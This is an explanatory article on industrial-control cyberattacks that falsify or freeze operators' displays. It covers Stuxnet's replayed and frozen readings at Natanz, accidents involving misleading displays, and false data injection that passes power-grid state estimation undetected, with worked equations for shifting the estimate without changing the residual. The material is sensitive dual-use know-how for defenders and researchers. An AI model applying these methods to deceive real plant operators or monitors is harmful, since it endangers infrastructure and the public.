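# Deceived and blinded operator displays in industrial control cyberattacks

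## How operators see a plant, and how that view can be attacked

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and screens that run a physical process such as a water works, a refinery or a power grid. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computing equipment that monitors or controls physical machinery, as opposed to office IT. Operators seldom see the process itself. They work in a control room, sometimes many kilometres from the pumps and breakers, and know the plant mainly through its instruments.

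An attacker who falsifies, freezes or cuts off those readings can hide a change in the process or lead staff to make a harmful change. Known cases include Stuxnet, the malware that replayed normal readings at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz; the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, when attackers blinded the dispatchers; and attacks on American water utilities in 2026. Displays also go wrong by accident, and official inquiries into those accidents show how trained people respond to misleading displays.

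### The path of a reading

An example tank has a floor area of 2 m² and a rim at 4.0 m, and it is filled to 3.0 m. Water flows in and out at 0.4 m³ a minute, so the level stays constant. A gauge measures the level, and the reading passes through several devices before anyone sees it.

NIST, the American standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a target and adjusts valves, motors or breakers accordingly. To falsify a water level reading at the source, an attacker needs access to the gauge, its calibration or its link to the controller. That is hard to get remotely, but if the gauge sends 3.0 m regardless of the actual level, every later device has only that number.

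The controller in this case is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps, motors or breakers. It works in repeated scans. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes them in *Manipulate I/O Image*, an entry in ATT&CK for ICS, its catalogue of attackers' methods. In each scan, the PLC copies the state of all its inputs into a table in memory, runs its program, and then writes the results to its outputs. The program reads the table rather than the physical inputs, according to MITRE's *I/O Image*. Engineers can override inputs to test a program, and an attacker with access to the controller's memory or its test functions can do the same. The gauge may then send 3.6 m while the table holds 3.0 m. The PLC's program, the server, the screen and the archive all use 3.0 m, so a PLC programmed to close the inlet at 3.5 m will leave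 it open. To detect such tampering, MITRE's *Detection of Manipulate I/O Image* (2025) relies partly on comparing the stored value with an independent measurement of the equipment's physical state.

From the PLC, the reading crosses a network by cable, telephone line, radio or satellite. Someone who gets between two devices can alter their traffic without any immediate sign, especially if the devices don't encrypt what they send, according to Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020) in *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems*, their paper on the catalogue's design. Older OT equipment often has no encryption, and NIST adds that it may also lack error logging and password protection. Altering the reading at this point deceives only the control room. The PLC still has the true level and keeps regulating the tank correctly, and a technician who connected a laptop to it on site would see the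 right number.

At the control centre, the reading reaches the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) server, whose software gathers readings from many controllers and passes on operators' commands. The server polls the field devices at set intervals, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, so even a screen that no one has tampered with is a little out of date. Whoever controls the server can feed a false level to every screen, alarm and archive that depends on it. A standby server is a poor defence because it receives the same data and may run the same corrupted software.

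Operators monitor and control the process through a human-machine interface (HMI). It is usually an application on an ordinary computer, so it is vulnerable to the methods attackers use against office machines. An attacker who changes only what one HMI displays deceives only the people using it. A second console, the server and the archive would still hold the true readings, and anyone who compared them with the altered display would find the discrepancy.

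No one can follow thousands of readings at once, so operators depend on an alarm list. The software raises an alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range. An attacker who widens the range or suppresses the alarm message can hide an event while every displayed number remains correct, because operators will take the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. The last stage on the path is the historian, the archive that engineers use for trends and reports. Altering it doesn't deceive the operators on shift, but it gives the engineers who investigate the next day a false record. The historian also stores false data introduced earlier on the path as if it were ordinary data.

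The closer to the sensor a reading is altered, the fewer true copies of it remain. Commands travel the same path in the opposite direction, and a screen may show the command an operator sent rather than what the valve did.

### When the outflow stops

Suppose the tank's outlet closes while the inlet stays open. The level now rises at the net inflow divided by the floor area:

(0.4 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.2 m a minute.

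The water starts 1.0 m below the rim, and the tank overflows in five minutes. A frozen screen shows a level of 3.0 m the whole time. Even a working screen, polled once a minute, would give the operator only about five readings in which to notice the rise.

Flow meters provide a check on the level. Engineers call the difference between a measured value and the value a model expects a residual. Here the model is just the water balance. If the meters show 0.4 m³ a minute coming in and nothing going out, the level after one minute should be 3.2 m. The screen shows 3.0 m, so the residual is −0.2 m, and the gap grows by another 0.2 m every minute. An alarm set at a discrepancy of 0.1 m would sound after 30 seconds.

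An attacker who also freezes the outflow reading at 0.4 m³ a minute defeats the check. The model then predicts a level of 3.0 m, which matches the screen, so the residual is zero while the tank overflows. Operators also can't tell from a large residual alone whether the data or the model is wrong, because a leak, a bad meter or an outdated model can each produce one.

### Protection systems

Plants where a fault could kill people usually have a separate protection system, which NIST calls a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. A float switch at 3.8 m, wired directly to a shut-off valve on the tank's inlet, would close the valve after four minutes whatever the screen showed.

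A safety system's value depends on its independence from the rest of the control system. Designers used to keep the two physically and logically apart. Some modern designs let them communicate, and a single vendor may supply both in one device. Operators can then see safety information on their ordinary screens, but an intruder in the control system may also have a path to the equipment meant to catch that system's failures.

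Protection systems have another weakness, which does not depend on a network. When ordinary control fails, people tend to notice quickly because the process misbehaves. A protection system rarely has to act, so, as Alexander and colleagues observe, its failures can stay hidden until it is needed. CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, a page from the American cybersecurity agency, similarly notes that reporting can look normal after an attacker has altered the protective logic.

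A version of the tank problem occurred without an attacker at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the disaster, records that a tank was filling with petrol overnight when its level display stopped rising at 03:05. Control room staff habitually relied on the tank's three level alarms, but all three depended on the same stuck reading, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it had been inoperative since its last test because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 06:00, and over 40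 people were injured.

### Denial, loss and manipulation of view

The MITRE catalogue distinguishes three kinds of attack on the operator's view.

- **Denial of view** is a temporary interruption that ends when the interference ends. MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) cites the attack on the sewerage system of Maroochy in Australia, where the intruder briefly shut an investigator out of the network, so that the investigator could not see the state of the system.
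- **Loss of view** is a sustained or permanent loss of readings that needs hands-on work at the equipment to repair. Among the cases in MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) is Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium producer, which had to switch to manual operations after the LockerGoga ransomware reached some of its production systems.
- **Manipulation of view** means that operators or controllers receive false information while the process is in another state. Stuxnet, with its replayed readings, is the standard example in MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020).

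Alexander and colleagues present denial, loss and manipulation as different magnitudes of consequence, related to recovery time. That fits denial and loss well enough, but it fits manipulation less well, because MITRE's definition allows a manipulation to be brief or sustained. Manipulation is distinct because plausible numbers keep arriving. If the tank's screen goes blank for two minutes and comes back, that is denial. If a technician has to drive out and reload the controller before any reading returns, that is loss. If the screen shows a steady 3.0 m while the water rises, that is manipulation. Frozen screens can make the categories harder to tell apart, because a communication failure may leave the last good value on display with nothing to mark it as old. An attacker who only cuts a link can then misinform the operator as much as one who forges the reading.

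Operators' control of a plant is separate from their view of it. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines loss of control as a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has subsided. Its example is a German steel mill where, according to a 2014 report by the federal security office, an attack caused control components to fail and led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace. Operators who lose control of the tank but keep their view can see the water rise but cannot stop it from their desks. If they have full control but a false view, they can close the inlet but see no reason to. One intrusion may take away both view and control. MITRE's *Denial of Control* also cites the Maroochy lockout, because the investigator could not send commands either.

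A false view can be worse than none, because operators notice a blank screen and can telephone the site, send someone to look, or run the equipment by hand. A false but believable reading gives them no reason to do any of this, and it can also lead them to take the wrong action.

Suppose the tank is working normally, with its level at 3.0 m and its inflow equal to its outflow. An attacker makes the displayed level fall by 0.2 m a minute and sets the displayed inflow to zero so that the figures agree. The supply appears to have failed and the tank appears to be draining, so a competent operator closes the outlet to save the remaining water. Because water is still flowing in, the real level then rises by 0.2 m a minute, and the tank overflows five minutes later. The attacker has not operated a valve, and the logs record an authorised person sending a legitimate command. More skill would not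 have helped, since a quicker operator would only have closed the outlet sooner. MITRE warns that operators with a manipulated view may issue command sequences that introduce faults or catastrophic failures.

### Displays that failed without an attacker

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed and then failed to close. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The utility had installed a control room light for this valve after the valve stuck open a year earlier. But the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The operators thought the light meant the valve was closed.

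Acting on this belief, the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They did so because the pressurizer's water level was high and they had been trained to worry about overfilling it. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. If they had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. Other indications pointed to the leak, but the operators had to pick them out from among more than 100 alarms in the early stages, and the printer that logged alarms ran over two hours behind.

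In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, the absence of alarms misled operators. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official inquiry, traces the start of the collapse to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. Nothing was set up to warn operators that the alarms had failed. At 14:41 the server hosting the software went down. The backup server took over with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds at times took as long as 59 seconds. The paper strip charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid value and drew straight lines, and there is no indication that any operator noticed.

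FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures because the machines had paged them automatically. They restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that its processes were running and assumed the problem was fixed. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still not working. From 15:05, high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped out of service one after another.

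The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have provided a second check. It had a state estimator, a program that calculates the most likely condition of a system from many imperfect measurements and a model. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with too large a residual, the mismatch between the data and the model. The error was in the model, which still showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected this and got a good result at 13:00, but had turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and went to lunch having forgotten to turn it back on.

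Colleagues discovered the omission at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the estimator failed again because the model did not include that outage. An engineer suspected that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent some 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption before someone phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

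At 14:32, another utility called FirstEnergy's operators to ask about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. More calls followed from other control rooms and from the company's own field staff. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the operators used the outdated information on their own system to discount what the callers told them. But that system was still collecting mostly valid measurements and sending them to the neighbouring utility and to MISO, so some callers knew more about FirstEnergy's grid than its own control room did.

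## Stuxnet at Natanz, 2007–2010: replayed and frozen readings

In the 2003 blackout, equipment failures left old values on FirstEnergy's charts. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, attackers falsified readings using Stuxnet, malware that was discovered in 2010. Accounts usually say that Stuxnet recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it damaged the centrifuges.

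That account merges two attacks. The earlier one raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges and replayed recorded readings. The later one changed the speed of the rotors and suspended the program that should have updated the readings, so the old values stayed in place. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis of both attacks, the control-system security consultant Langner (2013) called the merged version the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, later repeated it to a committee of the US Congress, saying that both versions recorded normal operation for weeks and then fed the recording to the monitoring stations (Zetter, 2025, *Fully Operational*).

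### The plant and its protection system

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed and very low pressure. At the time of the attacks, Iran ran its IR-1 centrifuges in cascades of 164, each divided into 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10. The enriched product left at one end and the depleted gas, called tails, left at the other.

The IR-1 was an old and unreliable design, and Iran made up for this with a Cascade Protection System. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves that could isolate it from the pipes when it began to shake. Its dot on the operators' screen then turned from green to grey, and the rest of the cascade kept running. But isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure on the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve, which a small dedicated pressure controller opened to release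 excess gas into a dump line.

### The overpressure attack: 21 seconds in a loop

The first attack infected the large Siemens PLCs that ran the protection system. Each PLC served up to six cascades. The malicious code placed itself between the electrical signals and the legitimate program. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged in both directions, so the plant behaved normally.

Researchers at the security company Symantec later found a complete copy of this version. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the code first waited for the enrichment process to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. It then copied the PLC's inputs once a second for 21 seconds. So the long period in Zetter's account was mostly spent waiting rather than recording.

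A short recording was enough because a steady process looks much the same from one minute to the next. During the attack, the code kept writing the 21-second recording over the table of inputs in the PLC's memory. In a two-hour attack, the loop would have run about 340 times. An exact repeat every 21 seconds is unnatural in a real signal, but only someone looking for repetition would notice it.

The legitimate program kept running during the attack. It read the false inputs, detected no fault and sent its usual commands, which no longer reached the valves. The control room screens and software alarms relied on the same inputs, so the screens showed a normal plant and the alarms stayed silent without the attackers having to tamper with either. Operators also lost control, since commands sent through the PLC had no effect.

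While the replay loop ran, the code closed the isolation valves on every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, which blocked the exits for product and tails. It also isolated between half and five-sixths of the centrifuges in each of the other stages, except stage 10, the feed stage, which it left fully open. In all, it cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It picked a random starting point within each stage, so the pattern varied from one attack to the next. Gas kept flowing into the feed stage and had no way out, so the pressure rose in the remaining 54 centrifuges.

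The exhaust valves should have relieved the excess pressure. Their pressure controllers worked independently of the main program, so replaying inputs to that program would not have kept the valves shut. Langner infers, "with some uncertainty left", that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors. A pressure controller uses stored calibration values to convert an electrical signal to a pressure. If someone overwrites those values, the controller can read any signal as normal pressure, however high the real pressure is, and never open the valve. In Langner's reconstruction, the attackers also had to recalibrate the sensors on the feed, product and tails lines, because high pressure at the feed and low pressure at the exits would otherwise have shut the feed valves and raised an alarm.

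If Langner is right, the attack falsified readings both in the main PLC, for the operators and the alarms, and in the small controllers next to the equipment, which had their own displays. A technician who distrusted the control room and checked one of these displays would presumably have seen a normal pressure there too.

McDonald and colleagues found that the build-up ended when the pressure near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or when a time limit expired, in most cases after about two hours. The code then opened nearly all of a second set of valves for about three minutes. It kept replaying readings and blocking changes for seven more minutes, then reset itself. Symantec thought these valves controlled the flow into and out of the stages. Langner disagreed because control room footage showed that gas could only flow out through them to a separate collecting pipe,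 and he concluded that the first fifteen must be the exhaust valves. If he was right, opening them at the end would have drained the excess gas before the true readings returned.

The physics makes damage plausible. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, put the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). (Atmospheric pressure is 760 torr.) Five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. An uneven deposit on a spinning rotor can unbalance it and destroy the centrifuge. The Institute estimated that one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or all 54 if the feed stage failed too.

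The code closely monitored pressure and centrifuge status, which suggests to Langner that the attackers meant to strain the rotors, stop in time, and let them break later for no apparent reason. He doubts that they wanted a mass failure, because solidifying gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily.

### The rotor-speed attack: a frozen program

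The second attack, in 2009 and 2010, targeted the Centrifuge Drive System. A smaller Siemens PLC controlled the 164 motors of one cascade through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* lists the commanded frequencies as 1,410, 2 and 1,064 hertz. Multiplied by 60, these are 84,600, 120 and 63,840 revolutions a minute (rpm).

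In the first sequence, the code raised the rotor speed from its normal value of about 63,000 rpm to 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes. The stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so an increase of about a third raises the stress by 80 percent. In the second sequence, roughly a month later, the code commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm and then speed back up, over fifty minutes in all. They would have passed through critical speeds, at which a rotor vibrates strongly and may break.

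The deception was simpler than in the first attack. The malicious code ran at the start of each PLC scan and then sent the PLC back to the beginning of the scan, so the legitimate program never ran. That program normally read each motor's speed from its converter and stored it in memory. While the program was suspended, the memory kept the speeds from before the attack, and any SCADA screen that read that memory would have shown those old speeds.

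A frozen reading would look suspicious for a quantity that normally fluctuates, such as the pressure in a stage. But the converters hold rotor speed constant for weeks, so operators expect to see the same number. Langner thinks this is why the attackers did not use a replay for rotor speed. Operators may not have been watching a speed display at all, since Langner found no screen of the relevant Siemens software in footage of the Natanz control rooms.

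Symantec agrees in its dossier that the malware halted the original program, but adds that Stuxnet recorded the motors' earlier frequencies and played them back to the Siemens SCADA software. It did this through hijacked functions in the Windows computer's library for communicating with the PLC. Langner's denial concerns replayed inputs inside the PLC, so the two accounts do not strictly conflict. McDonald and colleagues found that the later version hijacked several functions, apparently for reading and writing PLC variables, that version 0.5 did not, which gives Symantec's account some support. Zetter's statement that the speed attack also replayed data may therefore be partly right, but the 21-second loop, with the legitimate program running on false inputs, was used only in the overpressure attack.

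Both versions also deceived the engineers. When someone used an infected computer to inspect the PLC's program, Stuxnet returned a clean copy, and if someone loaded a fresh program, Stuxnet infected it during the transfer. Zetter told Congress that the engineers knew they had a problem with the centrifuges but could not find the cause.

### How analysts came to merge the attacks

The version that spread around the world in 2010 carried both the replay code and the speed-changing code, although only the speed attack was active. Analysts found both before anyone had identified the earlier version. Langner's team wrongly assumed at first that the two attacks ran together, and then that the simpler speed attack had come first.

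Langner (2011) also disagreed with Symantec about the pressure code. In its updated dossier of February 2011, Symantec judged the code unfinished because it lacked a function it needed to start. Langner found it implausible that the attackers had disabled the code deliberately, and argued that the missing data might come from the plant's own software. He did not claim that the attack had run at Natanz, only that nobody knew whether it had.

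Version 0.5 largely settled whether the pressure-attack code in the later version was unfinished or left over from an earlier attack. It contained the part missing from the later version, and its pressure attack was complete. Symantec had been right that the later code was inactive, but that code was left over from the completed attack. Someone had submitted version 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec did not describe it until February 2013.

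### How much damage Stuxnet did

The code shows what the attackers intended. Evidence of what happened to the centrifuges is much weaker, because outsiders do not know how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

The best-known estimate, about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, comes from the same Institute. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used quarterly inspection reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. The Institute concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, or roughly six cascades, in late 2009 or early 2010.

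IR-1 centrifuges often broke even without an attack, at a rate of up to ten percent a year according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose a little over 200 in three months, so ordinary breakage would not explain a loss of 1,000. Stuxnet fits both the timing of the loss and the design of the machine. Stuxnet's normal frequency of 1,064 hertz matches the IR-1's, and at 1,410 hertz the rotor wall would move at 443 metres a second, close to the aluminium's limit.

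Albright and colleagues were cautious about the link. They could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter Stuxnet looked for. The centrifuges could also have failed because they were a bad batch, although that would not explain why they had lasted so long. The trouble in that section may have begun before the infection. The number of its cascades receiving gas fell from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August, while the first known version of Stuxnet that attacked centrifuge speeds dates from late June and might have needed months to reach the plant. It is also unclear whether the rotors reached the commanded speeds. Fifteen minutes may have been too short to reach 1,410 hertz, and the frequency may have dropped by less than 200 hertz in fifty minutes.

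The evidence for the pressure attack is even thinner. Up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed when the plant started up, close to the Institute's estimate for the valve attack, but inexperienced operators could also have caused those crashes. The IAEA's figures also show that for most of 2007, and again from late 2008, the plant used more gas than its output of enriched uranium would normally require. The attack could have sent some of that gas to the dump tanks, but so could ordinary breakdowns. The Institute called its conclusion preliminary.

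Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the 1,000 centrifuges disappeared. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down". *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of impact circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version may even have helped Iran on balance. Langner estimates a delay of two years but thinks that destroying every running machine would have achieved no more, because Iran kept thousands of spares. In Langner's view, the benefit of the deception was that Iranian engineers blamed themselves and their equipment.

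The timing and the design of the code make it reasonable to infer that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, but no one has confirmed it. The evidence that the malware could hide its manipulation from the plant's instruments is much stronger, because two independent teams found the mechanisms in the code.

### What could have exposed each attack

During the pressure attack, a gauge with its own sensor and display, connected to neither the PLC nor the pressure controllers, would have shown the rise. A second console would have shown the same looped recording as the first. A separate vibration monitor might have revealed the attack. The attack code itself probably monitored the real vibration signals so it could stop in time, while the protection program that was supposed to act on them received the recording. Someone in the hall who compared the valve positions with the screen might also have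 noticed that 110 centrifuges were shut off.

The attack was fragile because it depended on exact knowledge of the plant. Langner points out that a small change in configuration could have made the attack fail or crash the controller's program, which the engineers would have noticed quickly. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

The speed attack left more traces. Langner argues that staff in the hall should have heard 164 rotors slow from 63,000 rpm almost to a standstill and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection. Stuxnet could also synchronise the attack across up to six cascades, nearly 1,000 machines, which would have made the change louder. But Albright and colleagues suggest that the frequency may have fallen by less than 200 hertz. If so, the rotors were still turning at over 50,000 rpm, and the change in pitch would have been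 easier to miss.

The speed attack also did not tamper with the Cascade Protection System. If rotors broke, their vibration sensors would have triggered the isolation valves, and grey dots would have appeared on the operators' screens. The attack therefore hid the cause of the damage but not the damage. However, grey dots were common at Natanz, so a few more would not have suggested sabotage.

Langner argues that an experienced engineer using controller diagnostics would sooner or later have found that the legitimate program was stopping for up to an hour, provided something first raised a suspicion about rotor speed. The infected SCADA software also queried the PLCs every five seconds for data that had no legitimate purpose, and Langner's team spotted this traffic in its laboratory. But the engineer would have needed a computer free of Stuxnet to examine the PLC's program, because an infected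 one returned the clean copy. Even with a clean computer, the engineer would have read the old speeds from the PLC's memory, so they would have had to measure the true speed at the motor or the converter.

As far as outsiders know, none of these checks exposed either attack. The speed-attack version spread to computers far from Natanz, and VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian anti-virus company, found it in 2010. In November 2010, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iranian staff had found the virus themselves and stopped it from doing harm. Within days, President Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

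### Langner's argument that others could copy the tactics

Stuxnet attacked only one particular arrangement of centrifuges and controllers, but Langner argues that other plants still have reason for concern, because its methods for deceiving the controllers would work on many industrial systems.

These methods relied on legitimate functions of the equipment rather than programming errors. Engineers need to write values into a PLC's memory, reconfigure smaller controllers and calibrate sensors, so manufacturers cannot easily remove these functions with an update, as they could correct an error. Langner noted that in 2013 there was still no update to prevent someone from overwriting a PLC's inputs. Isolating the plant from the internet did not keep Stuxnet out, because contractors carried infected laptops and memory sticks inside.

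Much of Stuxnet's cost also came from its unusual target. The attackers needed secret information about Natanz and, Langner believes, a working test cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride. Power stations and waterworks use standard products from a few suppliers, often in similar configurations, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a good deal about the others. An attacker could hit many such plants with cruder methods and accept some failures. Stuxnet is now easier to study because an unidentified researcher published a reconstruction of its code in September 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code*.

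This argument has proved only partly right. Zetter told Congress that experts had expected many imitations soon after 2010, but that the first attacks of comparable seriousness, against Ukraine's power grid, came in 2015 and 2016. Reusable tools appeared later. At the same hearing, Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, described PIPEDREAM, discovered in 2022, as the first such malware usable against many different industries.

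Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because its makers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. This may explain why replayed readings have spread more slowly than disruption. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, or who wants the credit, can save that money and cut off the operators' view instead.

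## False measurements that pass a power grid's consistency check, from 2009

Stuxnet hid its attacks by falsifying the readings of individual controllers. A power grid's control centre is harder to deceive this way because it runs a program called a state estimator, which compares readings from many substations and can reject one that contradicts the others. In 2009, three computer scientists showed that an attacker who knows the grid well enough can choose false readings that agree with all the rest. They called this false data injection.

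### Why control centres compute the grid's state

A transmission grid connects power lines at junctions called buses, where generators feed in power and towns and factories draw it off. The grid's state is the voltage and phase angle at every bus. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus, and power flows from the bus that is ahead to the one that is behind. Anyone who knows the state and the electrical properties of the lines can calculate the flow on every line, even one without a meter.

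Meters measure flows directly, but every meter has some error, some meters fail, and operators can't tell from a single reading whether it is wrong. Operators also need to know which lines would overload if the grid lost a line or generator. Contingency analysis software lists these lines by simulating each loss in turn, starting from the estimated state. Dispatch software uses that list when it sets the output of the generators, so an error in the estimated state can change what the generators do as well as what the screens show.

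The estimator starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table with a row for each meter and a column for each angle. Its entries depend on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties. This equation is the simplified, linear "DC" model, which treats all voltages as equal and ignores losses. The full "AC" model replaces Hx with a non-linear function, h(x).

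Because of the errors, no set of angles fits all the readings exactly. The estimator picks the set with the smallest sum of squared errors and gives precise meters more weight. The solution to this weighted least-squares problem is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal table that holds, for each meter, one divided by the variance of its error.

The estimator then checks the estimated state against the actual readings, z. Perfect meters would give the readings Hx̂ if the estimated state were correct, so the residual is z − Hx̂. The software computes the residual's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Engineers set a threshold for the norm from the statistics of ordinary meter errors, so that false alarms stay at a tolerable rate. If the norm exceeds the threshold, the software flags the data as containing bad readings. It then commonly discards the reading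 with the largest residual relative to its expected error and runs the calculation again.

### A grid with three buses

Suppose three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, with a meter on each line. The flow on a line is 10 times the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, with power in units of 100 MW and angles in radians. The angles at buses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.05, 0.03 and 0, so the flows are P12 = 0.2, P23 = 0.3 and P13 = 0.5. The angle difference between bus 1 and bus 3 is the same by either route, so the readings must satisfy P12 + P23 = P13. This is the estimator's only check, because there are three readings and two unknown angles.

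An attacker raises only the P12 reading by 0.1. The readings are now 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which break the rule by 0.1. Least squares with equal weights spreads the discrepancy evenly and estimates flows of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533. Each reading differs from its estimate by 0.033, and the norm of the residual is 0.1 ÷ √3, or about 0.058. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, a threshold of about 0.02 gives false alarms 5 percent of the time, so this attack sets off the alarm. But the residuals don't show which meter is wrong, because all three are the same size. Identifying it would require more meters.

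If the attacker also lowers the reading of P23 by 0.1, the readings are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The rule holds again and the residual is zero. The estimator puts the angle at bus 2 at 0.02 instead of 0.03, so the screen shows 30 MW on a line that carries 20 MW, and 20 MW on a line that carries 30 MW.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works in a grid of any size. The attacker chooses a list of errors, c, for the estimated angles, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate and the new residual are:

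(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate shifts by c and the residual stays the same, however large c is. In the triangle, c is 0 for bus 1 and −0.01 for bus 2, and Hc gives the changes of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.

The false readings are what the meters would send, ordinary errors included, if the grid really were in the false state, so a more sensitive threshold would not help. To expose the attack, the control centre needs information that the attacker has not altered or does not have.

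### How many meters an attacker needs

In the triangle, the attacker changed two of the three meters. Control centres usually also measure the net power that enters or leaves the grid at each bus. A false angle at bus 2 changes the expected net power at all three buses, so an attacker would have to falsify those three meters too, making five of six. In a large grid, the attack involves a smaller share of the meters, because the angle at a bus affects only the flows on the lines that meet there and the net power at that bus and the buses at the other ends of those lines.

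Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on five IEEE test systems, standard model grids with between 9 and 300 buses. They assumed a meter at every bus and at both ends of every line. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four in each system, even in the largest, which has 1,122. Four are enough because only four meters respond to the angle of a bus with a single line: one at each end of the line and one at each of the two buses it connects. This smallest attack has a modest effect, misstating the power that a single bus at the edge of the grid supplies or consumes.

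More ambitious attacks required altering more meters. Shifting one chosen angle without changing any others took fewer than 40 meters in the 300-bus system, and typically ten or fewer. Shifting ten chosen angles took between 50 and 140. An attacker who could not choose which meters to alter did worse. With a random 30 percent of the meters, an undetectable attack was possible about 60 percent of the time in the 300-bus system, but only about 10 percent of the time in the 118-bus system.

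### From false loads to overloaded lines

A false state does no physical damage until a person or a program acts on it. Much of the later research concerns load redistribution, an attack that makes the dispatch software move generation to the wrong places. The attacker overstates some loads and understates others, keeps the total unchanged, and alters the line readings to match. The attacker leaves the generators' readings accurate, because power plants and control centres are in close contact and would probably notice a discrepancy. According to *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (2019), researchers usually limit the change in each load to 20 percent of its true value, since an operator would easily spot a larger sudden jump.

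The triangle can illustrate this too. Suppose the generator at bus 1 produces 0.7. Bus 2 has a more expensive generator, which also produces 0.7, and a load of 0.6. Bus 3 has a load of 0.8. These figures give the same true flows as before, and line 1–3 is at its limit of 0.5.

The attacker reports the load at bus 2 as 0.72 and the load at bus 3 as 0.68, changes of 20 and 15 percent. The matching line readings are P12 = 0.24, P23 = 0.22 and P13 = 0.46. Line 1–3 now seems to have room for another 0.04, so the dispatch software moves 0.12 of production from bus 2 to the cheaper generator at bus 1. This adds a third of the shifted power to the flow on line 1–3. The screen shows the line at its limit of 0.50, but the line actually carries 0.54, 8 percent over the limit.

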